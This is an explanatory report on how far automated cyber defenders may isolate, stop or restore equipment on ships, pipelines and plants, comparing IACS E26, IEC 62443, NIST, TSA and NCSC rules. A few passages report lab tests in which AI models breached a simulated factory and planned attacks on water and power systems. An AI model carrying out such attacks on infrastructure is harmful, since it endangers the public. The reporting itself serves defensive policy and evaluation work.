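# Limits on what automated cyber defenders may isolate, shut down or restore in critical infrastructure

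## Why a defensive action can endanger a running plant or ship

Automated cyber defence is software that detects an attack on a computer network and acts against it without waiting for a person. In an office it mostly protects data. The networks of ships, power stations, pipelines, waterworks and factories also contain computers that open valves and run motors. Engineers call these computers and networks operational technology (OT), as distinct from office information technology (IT). A defensive action on OT can stop a turbine or leave a ship without steering, so how much an automated defender can safely do on its own depends on the machinery as well as the attack.

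### A ship's engine and its cooling water

On a cargo ship, for example, the main engine is a large diesel that drives the propeller, and pumps push fresh water around its cylinders to cool them. A controller, the small industrial computer also called a PLC (programmable logic controller), reads the water's temperature and pressure and adjusts a valve; if the pressure drops, it starts a standby pump. Another controller sets the engine's speed according to the position of a lever on the bridge. The engineer on watch monitors both controllers on an operator screen and can also use it to start a pump or change a setting. Network cables connect the controllers, screens and alarms, and a link to shore often lets the manufacturer service the engine remotely.

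A safety instrumented system is separate from all this. The term comes from the process industries, and on a ship it is usually just called the engine's safety system. It has its own sensors and logic, and its only job is to bring the engine to a safe state, a predefined condition in which the equipment presents the least danger, when a measurement crosses a limit. It slows the engine if the cooling water runs too hot and stops it if the shaft turns too fast. It responds only to heat and speed, whether the cause is a worn pump or an intruder.

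Suppose that security software notices a laptop sending unusual commands to the cooling controller and cuts the controller off from the network. At best, the controller keeps regulating the valve from its own sensors, and the engineer loses only her view of it. But on some ships the order to start the standby pump may travel over the same network connection. If the working pump then weakens, the standby pump does not start, the water heats up, and the safety system slows or stops the engine. In a narrow channel the ship may then run aground, even though every device on board worked correctly. If the laptop belonged to a technician doing routine maintenance, the software's response was false containment, meaning action against legitimate activity, and it would have caused the accident without any attack.

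Isolating an office laptop does little harm by comparison. Its owner cannot read email until the help desk has checked the machine and, if the suspicion was wrong, reconnected it. But a running engine still has heat and momentum while somebody investigates. Although a factory press is usually safest at a standstill, a ship in traffic needs propulsion and steering to stay safe, so stopping the engine is not always the cautious choice.

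### Who writes the rules

Much of the technical rulebook for merchant ships comes from classification societies, which are private bodies such as DNV and Lloyd's Register. They review a ship's design, inspect it during construction and service, and issue the certificates its owner needs to insure it and operate it commercially. Their international association, IACS, writes "unified requirements" that each member society applies. *Cyber resilience of ships* (IACS, 2023), usually cited as UR E26, covers the ship as a whole. Its companion, UR E27, sets minimum requirements for the systems and equipment that suppliers deliver to the shipyard.

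E26 applies to passenger ships, and to cargo ships and high-speed craft of 500 gross tonnage or more, on international voyages. It also applies to mobile offshore drilling units of 500 gross tonnage or more and to self-propelled offshore construction units. It is not mandatory for warships, fishing vessels or small cargo ships, though classification societies may use it as guidance for them. IACS published a first version in April 2022 and withdrew it before it took effect. The revised text applies to ships whose owner and shipbuilder signed the construction contract on or after 1 July 2024, so a ship ordered in spring 2024 is exempt even if it was delivered in 2026.

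The requirement covers any onboard equipment that depends on software, which IACS calls a computer-based system (CBS), if its compromise could endanger people, the ship or the environment. This includes the systems for propulsion, steering, electrical power, fire detection, ballast and watertight doors. IACS classes the services behind these systems as "primary essential services" if they must run continuously to maintain propulsion and steering, and as "secondary" if they need not run continuously but are still necessary for safety. An engine's cooling pumps are primary because propulsion soon fails without them.

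E26 also requires the yard to divide these systems into security zones. Each zone groups systems with the same protection needs and is joined to other zones only through controlled connections such as firewalls. In the example above, the cooling and propulsion controllers could share a machinery zone, while the navigation equipment and the safety system would each have their own. The crew's wireless internet would be an untrusted network outside all the zones.

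Zones and the "conduits" between them are terms from IEC 62443, a series of International Electrotechnical Commission standards for securing all kinds of industrial automation. Separate parts address the companies that run plants, the integrators that assemble them and the manufacturers of their components. The series defines four security levels, ranging from protection against accidental misuse to protection against attackers with extensive resources, and E27 takes much of its list of security capabilities from it. An important principle for automated defence in IEC 62443 is that a security measure must not impair an essential function, meaning one that maintains the safety, control or availability of the equipment, unless a risk assessment supports it. The standards are voluntary unless a contract, a regulator or another rulebook makes them binding, whereas a new ship within E26's scope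 must meet E26 to obtain its class certificate.

### The ladder of defensive actions

A containment action is any act meant to stop an attack from spreading or doing harm. The table lists the main ones roughly in order of intrusiveness, along with the monitoring and recording that precede them and the repair that follows.

| Action | What happens to the equipment | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
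| Observe traffic | Nothing, provided the software only listens | Nothing to undo |
| Log events | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Require a stronger login | It keeps running; people take longer to reach its controls | Yes, by changing a setting |
| Block one connection | It keeps running; the data or commands on that connection stop | Yes, within seconds, if the process has not yet reacted |
| Isolate a zone | It runs on local control; outside views and commands disappear | Usually, after checks that both sides agree on the current state |
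| Stop equipment | Motion, flow or power ceases | Only by a restart, which can take minutes or months |
| Reload and restart a controller | The controller stops controlling while new software loads | Only with a sound copy of the old software; the contents of working memory are lost |

Even the least intrusive defensive actions are not always harmless. Software can observe a network by listening or by querying its devices, but some older controllers stall when they receive an unexpected message. IACS cautions that running diagnostic functions may sometimes affect a system's performance, and it accepts intrusion detection systems only if they are passive. Logging is safer, and investigators depend on it later, but it does not stop an attacker.

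Stronger logins can delay someone who needs to reach a control quickly, such as an engineer who has to find her phone while an engine overheats. E26 requires multi-factor authentication (a password plus, for instance, a code from a separate device) for anyone who connects from an untrusted network. It exempts operator screens that need immediate access, provided they are in an area with physical access control.

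Blocking a connection or isolating a zone is easy to undo on the network, but undoing it does not reverse what happened to the physical process in the meantime. Reconnecting the cooling controller will not cool an engine that has already overheated. These actions are therefore reversible only for a limited time, which depends on how fast the water heats, the tank fills or the pressure builds. E26 requires that a ship's crew be able to isolate a zone without affecting the primary functionality of the systems inside it, a design requirement meant to lengthen that time.

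Stopping equipment to contain a cyberattack can cause physical harm at the plant. Some machines tolerate a stop well, but if an aluminium smelter loses power for several hours, the metal can freeze in its cells, and the owner may need months to bring them back. Reloading a controller is the riskiest action because it changes what the equipment will do from then on. A defender that loads the wrong version of a program, or a copy that the attacker has altered, causes lasting damage and may erase the evidence of how the attack worked.

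Ranking actions by intrusiveness gives only a rule of thumb, because an action's effect depends on what relies on the affected equipment or connection at that moment. Blocking the one connection that carries the start command for a standby pump can be far worse than stopping a ballast pump in port. A defender therefore cannot determine how intrusive an action is from its name alone.

### Trips, playbooks and learned agents

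Industrial plants have used automatic protection for generations, so what is new about automated cyber defenders is more how they choose an action than that they act without a human.

A fixed automatic trip takes one action when one condition is met. For example, the safety system cuts the fuel when the shaft exceeds its speed limit. Engineers can list every circumstance in which the trip will act and test each one before the ship sails. Cyber security also uses simple trips, and E26 already makes a very narrow one mandatory on new ships. For remote maintenance, the system must block the next login attempt for a set time after a set number of failed attempts, without waiting for a human decision.

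A playbook is a response procedure that people write in advance and that people or software carry out. If an unknown device appears in the machinery zone, the playbook might be to block the device's network port, alert the engineer, and isolate the zone if she confirms an attack. A playbook can have branches and combine many observations, but a person chose every branch and a reviewer can read all of it. It is weak in situations that its writer did not foresee.

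A learned agent learns from training which actions to choose. In reinforcement learning, the most common method in this field, the software tries actions in a simulated network, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and over many attempts settles on a policy, a mapping from what it observes to what it does. Other agents use a language model. Because nobody wrote down that a particular mixture of alerts should lead to isolating the machinery zone, the agent may cope with an attack that no playbook describes, but a reviewer can only test its behaviour, not read it like a written procedure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cyber security agency CISA issued with partner agencies in Australia, Europe and elsewhere, warns of models of an industrial process that drift over time. It also lists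 the bypassing of safety processes among the risks that owners must manage.

How an agent chooses its actions is separate from how drastic those actions are. A simple automatic trip can stop a ship's engine, and an owner could limit a very sophisticated agent to writing log entries.

Trained cyber defenders that act as well as monitor came largely out of military research. NATO set up a research group on them, IST-152, in 2016, and the group published its first design in 2018. A major revision, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), describes an agent that runs on a single platform, such as a vehicle, vessel or drone, where an enemy has already compromised at least one computer. The enemy may be jamming communications, which would prevent specialists elsewhere from helping, and the people on board probably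 lack the skill or time to fight malware themselves. The agent must therefore sense, plan, act and learn mostly alone, although the design allows remote human control whenever a link exists.

Kott and colleagues concede that the agent's actions cannot in general be guaranteed to preserve the functions or data of friendly computers, and that an action may "break" the machine it was defending. They propose confining destructive actions to the agent's own computer, putting them under rules of engagement, and weighing the remaining risk against the death or destruction the enemy might cause if the agent did nothing. This argument is reasonable for a vehicle under fire, but it applies poorly to a merchant ship or a waterworks, where the attacker's purpose is often unclear and the defensive action may be more dangerous than the attack.

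In June 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute in London published a civilian assessment, *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), based on 23 interviews and two literature reviews. It found that researchers had concentrated on software that detects attacks and had largely neglected software that responds to them, and that nobody had yet deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally. In CSET's edition of the study, the finished agent would take high-stakes decisions within authorised bounds but without explicit prior approval. Most of the people consulted regarded partial autonomy as a necessary stage towards that goal. One of the study's recommendations is that policymakers set thresholds for how much authority an agent may receive, matched to the risk of its decisions and perhaps modelled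 on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

In April 2026 the US Army brought in more than a dozen technology and security companies to advise it on where to invest in automated defences, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

### How long a human defender has

In 2023, Lohn and Knack's team found that software raised the alarm and a person decided what to do. This arrangement works as long as the person decides before the attacker has finished. The team cites HermeticWiper, malware that disabled computers in Ukraine on the eve of the Russian invasion in February 2022. Within hours, engineers had analysed it and published a way to recognise it, yet it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later. The delay between alarm and action can be longer in a plant than in an office, because the analyst who understands the alarm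 seldom understands the boiler and has to find someone who does.

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, published a series of laboratory tests of AI attackers on 6 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that the company built an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm, and gave advanced AI models eight attack objectives. The models achieved all eight. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

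InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek report on the study, says the models had to stop for human approval before exploiting any vulnerability and before any action with a physical effect. The operators gave them the boundaries of the network and general directions, but no source code or technical documents. Firewalls, segmentation and software on individual computers delayed or blocked some steps, and in one test a local control setting prevented a motor from starting remotely, but the models often then found another way.

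The result warrants some caution. InfoCom describes it as preliminary. An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, lists further limits: Booz Allen did not name the models, it chose both the objectives and the environment, and nobody has yet replicated the work independently. Booz Allen also earns money from the problem it measured. Its sales page, *OT Cybersecurity for Business*, advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems. In September, Booz Allen (2026) announced a threat report on AI attackers and a product to counter them in the same press release. None of this makes the tests wrong, but it does mean the company has little reason to choose a laboratory in which attackers struggle.

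The 16-minute figure comes from a single run, and Help Net Security does not report whether the clock kept running while the model waited for approval. Its account also does not mention human defenders working against the models, so the figure measures how fast an attacker can move through a plant unopposed. The eight-out-of-eight result counts objectives reached and does not give a success rate per attempt.

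A test by a second company, the cyber security firm Frenos, offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on water and power systems using information it supplied. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* gives success rates between 89.5% and 92.9% for the three best commercial models, compared with 36.2% for the strongest foreign open-weight model and 5.2% for the strongest American one. Frenos stressed that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker did not have, and that the test did not show models finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction.

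Outside the laboratory, the record is mixed. In May, the industrial security firm Dragos reported an intrusion into Mexican government organisations, according to Help Net Security. The attacker used commercial AI to identify a water-sector system as a possible route to operational technology (OT), but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls. Over the past six months, attackers have also disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

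The evidence that human response has become too slow is suggestive, and it comes mostly from companies that sell the remedy. Even if the 16-minute figure is accurate, whether that is enough time depends on who must respond. An engineer who is already at the operator screen and knows which cable to pull could do a good deal in 16 minutes. A shipping company's security office ashore must first understand the alarm and then reach the ship, so it might not approve a response before the attacker was inside the control zone.

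## Isolating devices and network zones

Isolation is the strongest containment action that leaves the machinery running, but it also cuts off data that other equipment or people may need. The case of the laptop that sends unusual commands to a cargo ship's cooling controller illustrates an isolation from beginning to end.

### Choosing where to cut

Isolation starts with an alert, and intruders are relatively easy to spot on control networks because the same devices exchange the same few messages all day. Alerts are harder to judge during maintenance, when technicians have good reason to connect laptops and change settings. Some plants switch off part of their monitoring during planned work to avoid false alarms. In January 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from six other countries issued *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. They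 warn that intruders can hide behind maintenance, and advise plants to verify that each job is legitimate and to keep the security team informed so that the alerts come back on afterwards. Ordering an automated defender to ignore all activity until the job is over would keep it from isolating equipment by mistake, but it would also ignore an intruder who struck during the work.

The defender must then choose where to cut the network. On the ship, it could disable the network port that the laptop is plugged into, block the connection between the machinery zone and the rest of the ship, or cut the ship's link to shore. Disabling the port disrupts almost nothing else, but it does not stop an intruder who has already moved from the laptop to the engineer's operator screen. Cutting off the whole zone would contain the intruder in that case, but it would also cut every other connection the zone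 had.

The defender needs an accurate map of the network to choose what to isolate. E26 requires the shipyard to draw a diagram of the zones and the connections between them, and the owner to show at the first annual survey that it is up to date. Maps of older plants are often less accurate. NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside a plant, which may appear on no diagram and still give an intruder a way in. The network's layout also limits what the defender can isolate. On a "flat" network, which has no internal boundaries, the defender can cut the plant off from the outside world but cannot separate one part from another.

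A person can isolate a device or network zone by turning a switch or pulling a cable, and software can do it by changing a firewall rule or disabling a port. Software is faster, but some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the intruder's existing session stays open until somebody clears it. The intruder may also control the firewall, which is why NCSC accepts isolation by rule change only if the network device is secure and up to date. If a ship's automated defender runs on a server ashore, cutting the ship's link to shore also disconnects the defender, which can't then check the result or reverse it.

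### Running without the missing data

Once the link is down, every system that relied on it has to handle the missing data. A controller may hold the last value it received, switch to a preset value, or treat the loss of data as a fault and stop. Holding the last value is sensible for sea temperature, which changes slowly, but dangerous for the level of a tank that is filling.

Isolation can also affect systems far from the isolated equipment. Many pipeline operators look for leaks by comparing the volume that enters a stretch of pipe with the volume that leaves it. If a defender isolates the station at one end, the comparison loses half its data. The operator then gets a false leak alarm or has no working leak detection until the link returns, even though all the equipment at the station may be working properly.

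IACS tries to remove such surprises while the ship is being designed. For each zone, the shipyard must describe how to isolate it and what happens as a result, and must demonstrate that the systems inside do not rely on data sent from other zones over IP networks. E26 also requires a record of each system's data dependencies, showing where a system needs a substitute for a missing input. A ship that fully met the independence requirement would hardly need this record, so IACS presumably expects some dependencies to remain after the design work.

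Before delivery, the shipyard disconnects every network that crosses the zone's boundary and shows a surveyor that the systems inside keep "adequate operational functionality". The shipyard can skip this test if it was already part of the equipment's certification. The owner repeats the test at later special surveys, normally held every five years, only if the systems have changed. A pass is good evidence that the zone can keep working when disconnected under test conditions, but weaker evidence that it could do so years later, with the engine at full load in a narrow channel.

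While the zone is disconnected, people may have to do work that the network normally does. SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, requires local backup controls for important machinery, and E26 adds that these controls, including the operator screen, must work without any connection to other systems. Somebody has to be at the controls to use them, so on a ship that leaves its engine room unattended at night, an engineer first has to get there. In a plant on land, a supplier who normally logs in remotely may have to send a technician, and NCSC advises owners to settle this in their contracts beforehand.

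Isolation also leaves in place whatever the intruder has already loaded. If the intruder has altered the cooling controller's program, the controller will keep running the altered version, and the security team ashore will no longer be able to monitor it.

Reconnection is the last step. The engineer may have changed settings by hand during the isolation, and the central control system may overwrite them with the old ones as soon as the link returns. Data that devices stored in the meantime may arrive all at once and overload the network. The intruder may also still be on the other side. Software that reconnects a zone whenever the alerts stop can let an intruder back in, because an intruder who has lost his connection causes no alerts. E26's clause on isolation requires instructions for cutting a zone off but sets no conditions for reconnecting it.

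### The ship rule on passive detection

Clause 4.3.1 of E26 is the closest thing in the ship rules to a ban on automated defence. It allows but does not require an intrusion detection system on board. The supplier of each computer-based system (CBS) being monitored must qualify the detector, and the crew who use it should have training. The detector must be passive and "not activate protection functions that may affect the performance of the CBS". The yard has to demonstrate this to the classification society, which also reviews the documents and tests the detector on board. IACS does not explain why the detector must be passive, but the likely concern is false containment.

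It is hard to read the clause as barring all automated response on new ships, because E26 itself requires some automatic security actions. The same clause requires networks to have protection against excessive traffic and the connection of unauthorised devices, and a network switch that blocks an unknown laptop does so without human approval. If the connection to a remote maintenance site drops, the system must log the remote user out automatically. Computers with ordinary operating systems must run anti-malware software, which is meant to find and remove malicious files, unless it would impair the functions the computer has to provide. IACS therefore accepts automatic security actions that people have set in advance and that are unlikely to disturb the equipment.

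Of the disconnections that software could make on a ship, ending a supplier's remote session is probably the one E26 restricts least. Nobody ashore can open a connection to an onboard system until a responsible person on board has explicitly accepted it, but E26 doesn't require a person's consent to close one. Each system must also be able to keep operating safely through an interruption during a remote session.

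It is less clear whether clause 4.3.1 applies when the detector and the response agent are separate programs. If the detector only raises an alert and the agent then decides whether to isolate the machinery zone, the clause's literal wording does not cover the agent, because the agent is not an intrusion detection system. An owner who wanted to install such an agent could argue this in good faith.

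But the argument has a serious weakness when the alert triggers the cut directly, with no person involved. The detector has then activated a protection function in the ordinary sense of the words, so the stricter reading is more convincing. The condition would achieve very little if a supplier could escape it by selling one product as two. A surveyor who sends suspicious traffic into the network during the commissioning test and sees the propulsion controls disconnect is unlikely to care which program gave the order. If an engineer confirms the alert first, the detector has remained passive on either reading.

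Even the stricter reading only covers protection functions that "may affect the performance" of a system. Isolating a zone can affect performance even though E26 requires each isolated zone to keep its "primary functionality", because performance is the wider term. An isolated cooling controller still cools the engine, which is its primary function, but it no longer reports to the operator screen or accepts commands from it. The word "may" also means that a possible effect is enough. The argument for exemption is much stronger for software that cuts the crew's wireless internet off from the rest of the ship than for software that isolates the machinery zone, because essential equipment should not depend on the crew's internet.

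### The switch and the paper plan

Clause 4.4.3 requires that it be possible to terminate network communication to or from a security zone. When the ship's incident response plan calls for isolation, the crew must be able to follow the plan's procedure, for instance by operating a physical on/off switch on the network device or disconnecting a cable. Instructions must be available and the device must be clearly marked. These methods require someone to be at the equipment, but they let the crew isolate a zone even if all security software has failed. The clause does not prevent an owner from adding an automatic way to isolate the zone as well.

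Clause 4.4.1 covers the plan itself, in which the owner must set out how to detect, respond to and limit cyber incidents, with the aim of confining damage to the network segment where it began. The plan must include the "breakpoints" at which to isolate compromised systems, the alarms that indicate an attack, and the major consequences to expect. A paper copy must be on board in case an attack disables the computers that hold the electronic one. IACS says the plan is meant to help "responsible persons" and advises keeping it simple.

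Clause 4.4.1 also says the plan must give priority to responses that need neither a shutdown nor a transfer to local control. Isolating a whole zone often means running it on local control, so this priority favours smaller cuts, such as one port or one connection, that leave the normal controls working. IACS also suggests switching to a standby unit where the ship has one. An automated defender that isolated the whole zone first, because this was the surest way to stop the attack, would have these priorities in the wrong order.

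A playbook fits these requirements well, because the plan already amounts to one and E26 does not specify that a person must carry out each step. Software that picks its own breakpoints does not fit, because the owner must show at the first annual survey, and later if the classification society asks, that the response to any incident followed the plan. An owner would struggle to show this if the software had isolated a zone at a point that was not in the plan, even if the isolation had worked.

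### Earlier and later versions

The 2022 version of IACS's *UR E26*, which IACS withdrew before it took effect, required that it be possible to "manually or automatically" terminate communication with a network segment. The text now in force omits "manually or automatically". This doesn't ban automatic isolation, since "possible to terminate" covers both methods, and even the old wording let the shipyard provide only a manual one. But an owner who wants automatic isolation can no longer cite a sentence that mentions it.

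Among other changes, yards could choose in 2022 between monitoring for unauthorised devices and protecting against them, but now they must protect against them. Too many failed remote logins blocked the login function altogether under the 2022 version, while the current one blocks only the next attempt, for a set time. Both versions require detectors to be passive, though the current one adds the test in front of the surveyor. IACS seems to have adjusted individual automatic actions according to the harm they might do, without moving generally towards or away from automation.

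No later revision appears to have changed the text. Russian Maritime Register of Shipping's *Requirements of IMO and IACS which enter into force* lists the new and amended IACS rules that apply from July 2026. The many changes listed include some on cables, batteries and steering controls, but none on E26. The list would not show a revision that took effect earlier, but DNV's *IACS URs for cybersecurity and their implications for newbuildings*, an announcement for a February 2026 webinar, still describes the requirements as those for ships contracted from 1 July 2024.

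Individual classification societies can go beyond E26. Bureau Veritas' *Rules on Cyber Security for the Classification of Marine Units* (2024) follow E26's structure for the label CYBER RESILIENT, which ships within E26's scope receive. They also offer a more demanding optional label, CYBER SECURE, whose rules on network protection have a section on intrusion prevention systems. Unlike detectors, these systems block traffic identified as hostile. A ship with the optional label must also meet the CYBER RESILIENT requirements, so the society evidently thinks that some automatic blocking can coexist with passive detection. People remain responsible under both labels. The master answers for the ship's safe cyber operations, and an onboard officer, who could be the chief engineer after suitable training, is in charge of emergency responses.

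### Standards and directives on land

Plants on land have no single equivalent of E26. The most widely used technical standard is IEC 62443-3-3 (2013), the part of the IEC series that lists the security capabilities of a complete control system. It applies the principle about essential functions to isolation. Security measures should not cause operators to lose protection, control or their view of the process, and essential functions must continue even if the devices guarding a zone's boundary cut off all traffic. An account needed for an essential function must never be locked, even temporarily. A defender that disabled the control-room operator's account after a suspicious login would therefore breach the standard, even if it had good reason for suspicion.

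For systems at the two higher security levels, the standard also requires two capabilities at the boundary. "Island mode" lets the system block all communication across its boundary, for instance during an attack on the company's office network. "Fail close" blocks all communication across the boundary if the firewall or other protective device breaks down, provided that this does not interfere with safety functions. Fail close has to be automatic because the block must take effect as soon as the device fails. For island mode, the standard requires only the capability and lets the owner decide who or what triggers it.

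This makes it safer for an automated defender to cut connections at the boundary than inside it. If a control system meets the standard, its designers have planned for complete disconnection at the boundary, and the essential functions should survive whether a person or a program makes the cut. The designers need not have planned for a cut between a controller and its operator screen, which could leave the operator unable to see what the controller is doing.

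The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 Revision 3, 2023), from the US standards agency NIST, is more permissive about detection than E26, which requires passive detectors. It includes intrusion prevention systems among the tools that can help monitor an OT network, but advises owners to make sure that monitoring tools do not harm the equipment's performance. It also lets owners choose whether a boundary device that fails should block all communication or let it through, whereas the IEC standard requires blocking at its higher levels. The guide is advice, and private companies are free to ignore it.

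NIST's condition is harder to meet than it looks, because an intrusion prevention system has to sit in the path of traffic to block it. Even if it never raises a false alarm, it can delay messages, or stop them altogether if it crashes.

In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down its pipeline for several days after ransomware struck its office computers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, then issued binding directives to the operators of critical pipelines. The July 2022 rewrite, Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02C, requires operators to separate IT from OT so that a compromise of one does not disrupt the other. They must list how the two depend on each other, control what crosses between zones, and prohibit communication with internet addresses that they know or suspect to be malicious.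 They must also have measures or manual controls for isolating the control systems when an incident in the office network threatens safety or reliability.

The directive is unusual in mentioning automated response by name. It requires operators to have procedures for a standardised response to incidents, and TSA gives as an example "security orchestration, automation and response", the industry term for software that runs playbooks. This gives little permission to automate isolation, because software that only opens a case and telephones the right people would also fit the term. Still, a pipeline operator who automates a prepared cut between IT and OT has more support in the text of the rules than a shipowner who automates the isolation of a machinery zone. The cut is also easier to defend, because the directive requires the operator to ensure that the pipeline can keep running without its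 office network.

### What belongs in an isolation plan

The fullest recent government advice on preparing for isolation is the last of the eight principles in the guidance from NCSC and its partners. They present the principles as goals, not minimum requirements. Where possible, owners should design OT with critical functions so that it can run independently of outside services. They should consider isolation before adding a connection, since each new one may create a dependency that makes later isolation harder. They should also ask whether the failure of a business system could shut down the physical process, and whether staff can carry on manually using a tested procedure.

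The guidance distinguishes three ways to isolate a site. An owner with a flat network or few security controls can isolate the site only by removing all external connections. An owner with well-separated services can disconnect just the affected ones. If an intruder has compromised a maintenance company, for example, the owner can withdraw that company's access until the risk has passed and leave the other suppliers connected. An owner with data diodes, devices whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction, can disconnect everything else and still send readings and logs out of the plant. The security team can then keep monitoring the site, which avoids one of the worst side effects of isolation.

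According to NCSC, some data flows may have to continue even during a large-scale isolation, because losing them could create unsafe conditions or do harm at a national level. Owners should identify these flows in advance and protect them with technical controls such as diodes. Owners with several sites also need a plan in case an attacker compromises something that all the sites share. They should test their plans regularly to check that the isolation works and doesn't interrupt their services.

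Someone who knows which flows must be exempted has to write them into an automated defender's limits before an attack. Software that sees only one substation's traffic cannot work out that a grid operator elsewhere relies on a reading from that substation to balance supply. The same applies to much of the plan, including supplier contracts and the number of staff available for manual operation, none of which shows up in network traffic.

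NCSC does not specify whether a person or a program should start an isolation. In an earlier principle, it recommends placing intrusion prevention systems that can block or quarantine hostile traffic in real time at critical network boundaries. It also describes firewalls that can read industrial protocols and distinguish commands that change settings from those that only request readings. A defender with such a firewall could stop the laptop from changing anything in the cooling controller while the engineer's screen continued to show the temperature, which would be far less disruptive than isolating the controller.

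However, it also advises that monitoring and analytics systems should have no direct control over OT assets, so that no single system has complete control of a critical function. A defender that both watches the network and sends commands to controllers would conflict with this advice. The conflict is smaller if the defender can only request that a separate firewall close a connection, though an intruder who took over the defender could still use it to cut the plant's connections.

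### Isolation by software acting alone

In the table, "open" means that the rule neither authorises nor forbids software to take the action without a person. The entries for NIST and NCSC are recommendations.

| Action | E26 (ships) | IEC 62443-3-3 | NIST SP 800-82 | TSA directive (pipelines) | NCSC guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse devices or traffic that nobody has authorised | Requires | Requires for traffic at zone boundaries from the second security level | Recommends | Requires between zones | Recommends |
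| End a remote session | Requires if the connection drops; otherwise open | Requires the capability, automatic or manual | Open | Open | Recommends for a compromised supplier; trigger open |
| Block a normally permitted connection on suspicion | Forbids to the detector if a system's performance may suffer; disputed for a separate agent | Open, unless it impairs an essential function | Permits if equipment performance does not suffer | Requires for suspect internet addresses; otherwise open | Permits at critical boundaries |
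| Isolate a zone or a whole control system | Requires a means for the crew; automatic trigger open, with the same limit on detectors | Requires the capability at the two higher levels; automatic if the boundary device fails, otherwise open | Owner chooses what happens if the boundary device fails; otherwise open | Requires the ability to isolate OT from IT; trigger open | Recommends a tested plan with exempted data flows; trigger open |
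| Reconnect | Forbids for remote access until a responsible person on board accepts; open for zones | Open | Open | Open | Only after the risk has passed; who decides is open |

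## Stopping equipment and falling back to a safe state

An engine's safety system acts on a measurement and can stop the engine without human approval. A cyber defender with the same power would act on a suspicion about who is sending commands. Most rules on stopping equipment assume a measurement, so applying them to a cyber defender takes some interpretation.

### How a safety system decides to stop

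The main standard for safety instrumented systems in refineries and chemical plants is IEC 61511, whose second edition appeared in 2016. Ships and nuclear plants follow their own rules, which are based on similar ideas.

A boiler's safety instrumented system might have three pressure sensors and close the fuel valve when any two of them read above the limit. That way, a single broken sensor can't shut the boiler down by itself or block a necessary shutdown.

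The engineers who specify the safety system must state which hazard it prevents, the value at which it trips, how fast it must act and what the safe state is. They also set a reliability target. At "safety integrity level 2", for example, the system may fail between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the times it is needed. They limit false trips too, because stopping needlessly and then restarting carries its own risks. The system must be separate enough from the normal controls that a fault in them cannot disable it. Once it has tripped, it normally stays tripped until a person resets it.

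SOLAS, the ship safety treaty, has similar rules for engines. Regulation 27 of its chapter II-1 requires automatic shut-off for failures, such as a loss of lubricating oil, that could quickly lead to complete breakdown, serious damage or explosion. Regulation 52, which covers ships whose engine rooms are unattended for part of the day, forbids automatic shutdown of the propulsion in less serious cases. Governments may also allow an override of the shut-off, so that a crew in danger can keep the engine running to save the ship, even if this destroys the engine. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular*, an older guideline on automated machinery, lists "continuity of vital services" and the tripping of unsafe machinery among the concepts to emphasise.

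Nobody needs to approve a safety trip at the time, because engineers made the decision when they chose the limit. They could decide in advance because the measured quantity is itself the danger, whatever caused it to reach the limit.

### A stop ordered on suspicion

An intrusion alert is only indirect evidence of harm. When a laptop sends unusual commands to an engine's cooling controller, a defender that stops the engine assumes that the sender is hostile, that the commands will take effect, that the effect will be dangerous, and that stopping the engine will be less dangerous. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. Engineers also cannot calculate a failure rate for the detector as they would for a valve, because attackers change their methods to avoid detection.

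False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a ship suffers one real attack on its engine controls every ten years, and its detector raises one false alarm a month. If every alarm stopped the engine, the ship would make 120 needless stops for each justified one, too many for the system to pass a safety review.

Still, a safety system does not protect against every attack. An engine's safety system, for example, will not stop a ship from heading for a reef if the engine is cool and well oiled. Attackers can also target the safety system itself. In 2017 intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia put malware, later named Triton, into the safety controllers. According to the security firm FireEye, the controllers shut the process down after a check between their redundant processors failed, and the owner discovered the intrusion only while investigating the shutdown.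 If the malware had passed that check, the plant might have kept running with safety controllers that the intruders could switch off. The argument for stopping equipment on suspicion of an attack is therefore strongest when the attacker may have disabled the safety system or could do harm that no physical limit would catch.

### The shutdowns at Hatch and Colonial Pipeline

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in the US state of Georgia went into an automatic emergency shutdown that lasted 48 hours. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, Brian Krebs's article in the *Washington Post* that June, traced the shutdown to a software update. An engineer had installed it on a business-network computer that collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system. The update was meant to keep data on the two systems synchronised, but the engineer did not know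 that the software worked in both directions. When the business computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system, and the safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the reactor. The plant's operator said that the safety systems had worked as designed and that there had been no danger. Its technicians later removed the network connections between the affected servers.

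The Hatch shutdown involved no attacker and no security software, but an automated defender could easily reproduce the false trigger. Security software routinely restarts office computers, and at Hatch restarting one was enough to stop a reactor. Cutting a connection could have a similar effect wherever the safety logic treats missing data as a dangerous reading. A defender forbidden to stop equipment may therefore still cause a stop by doing something that looks harmless.

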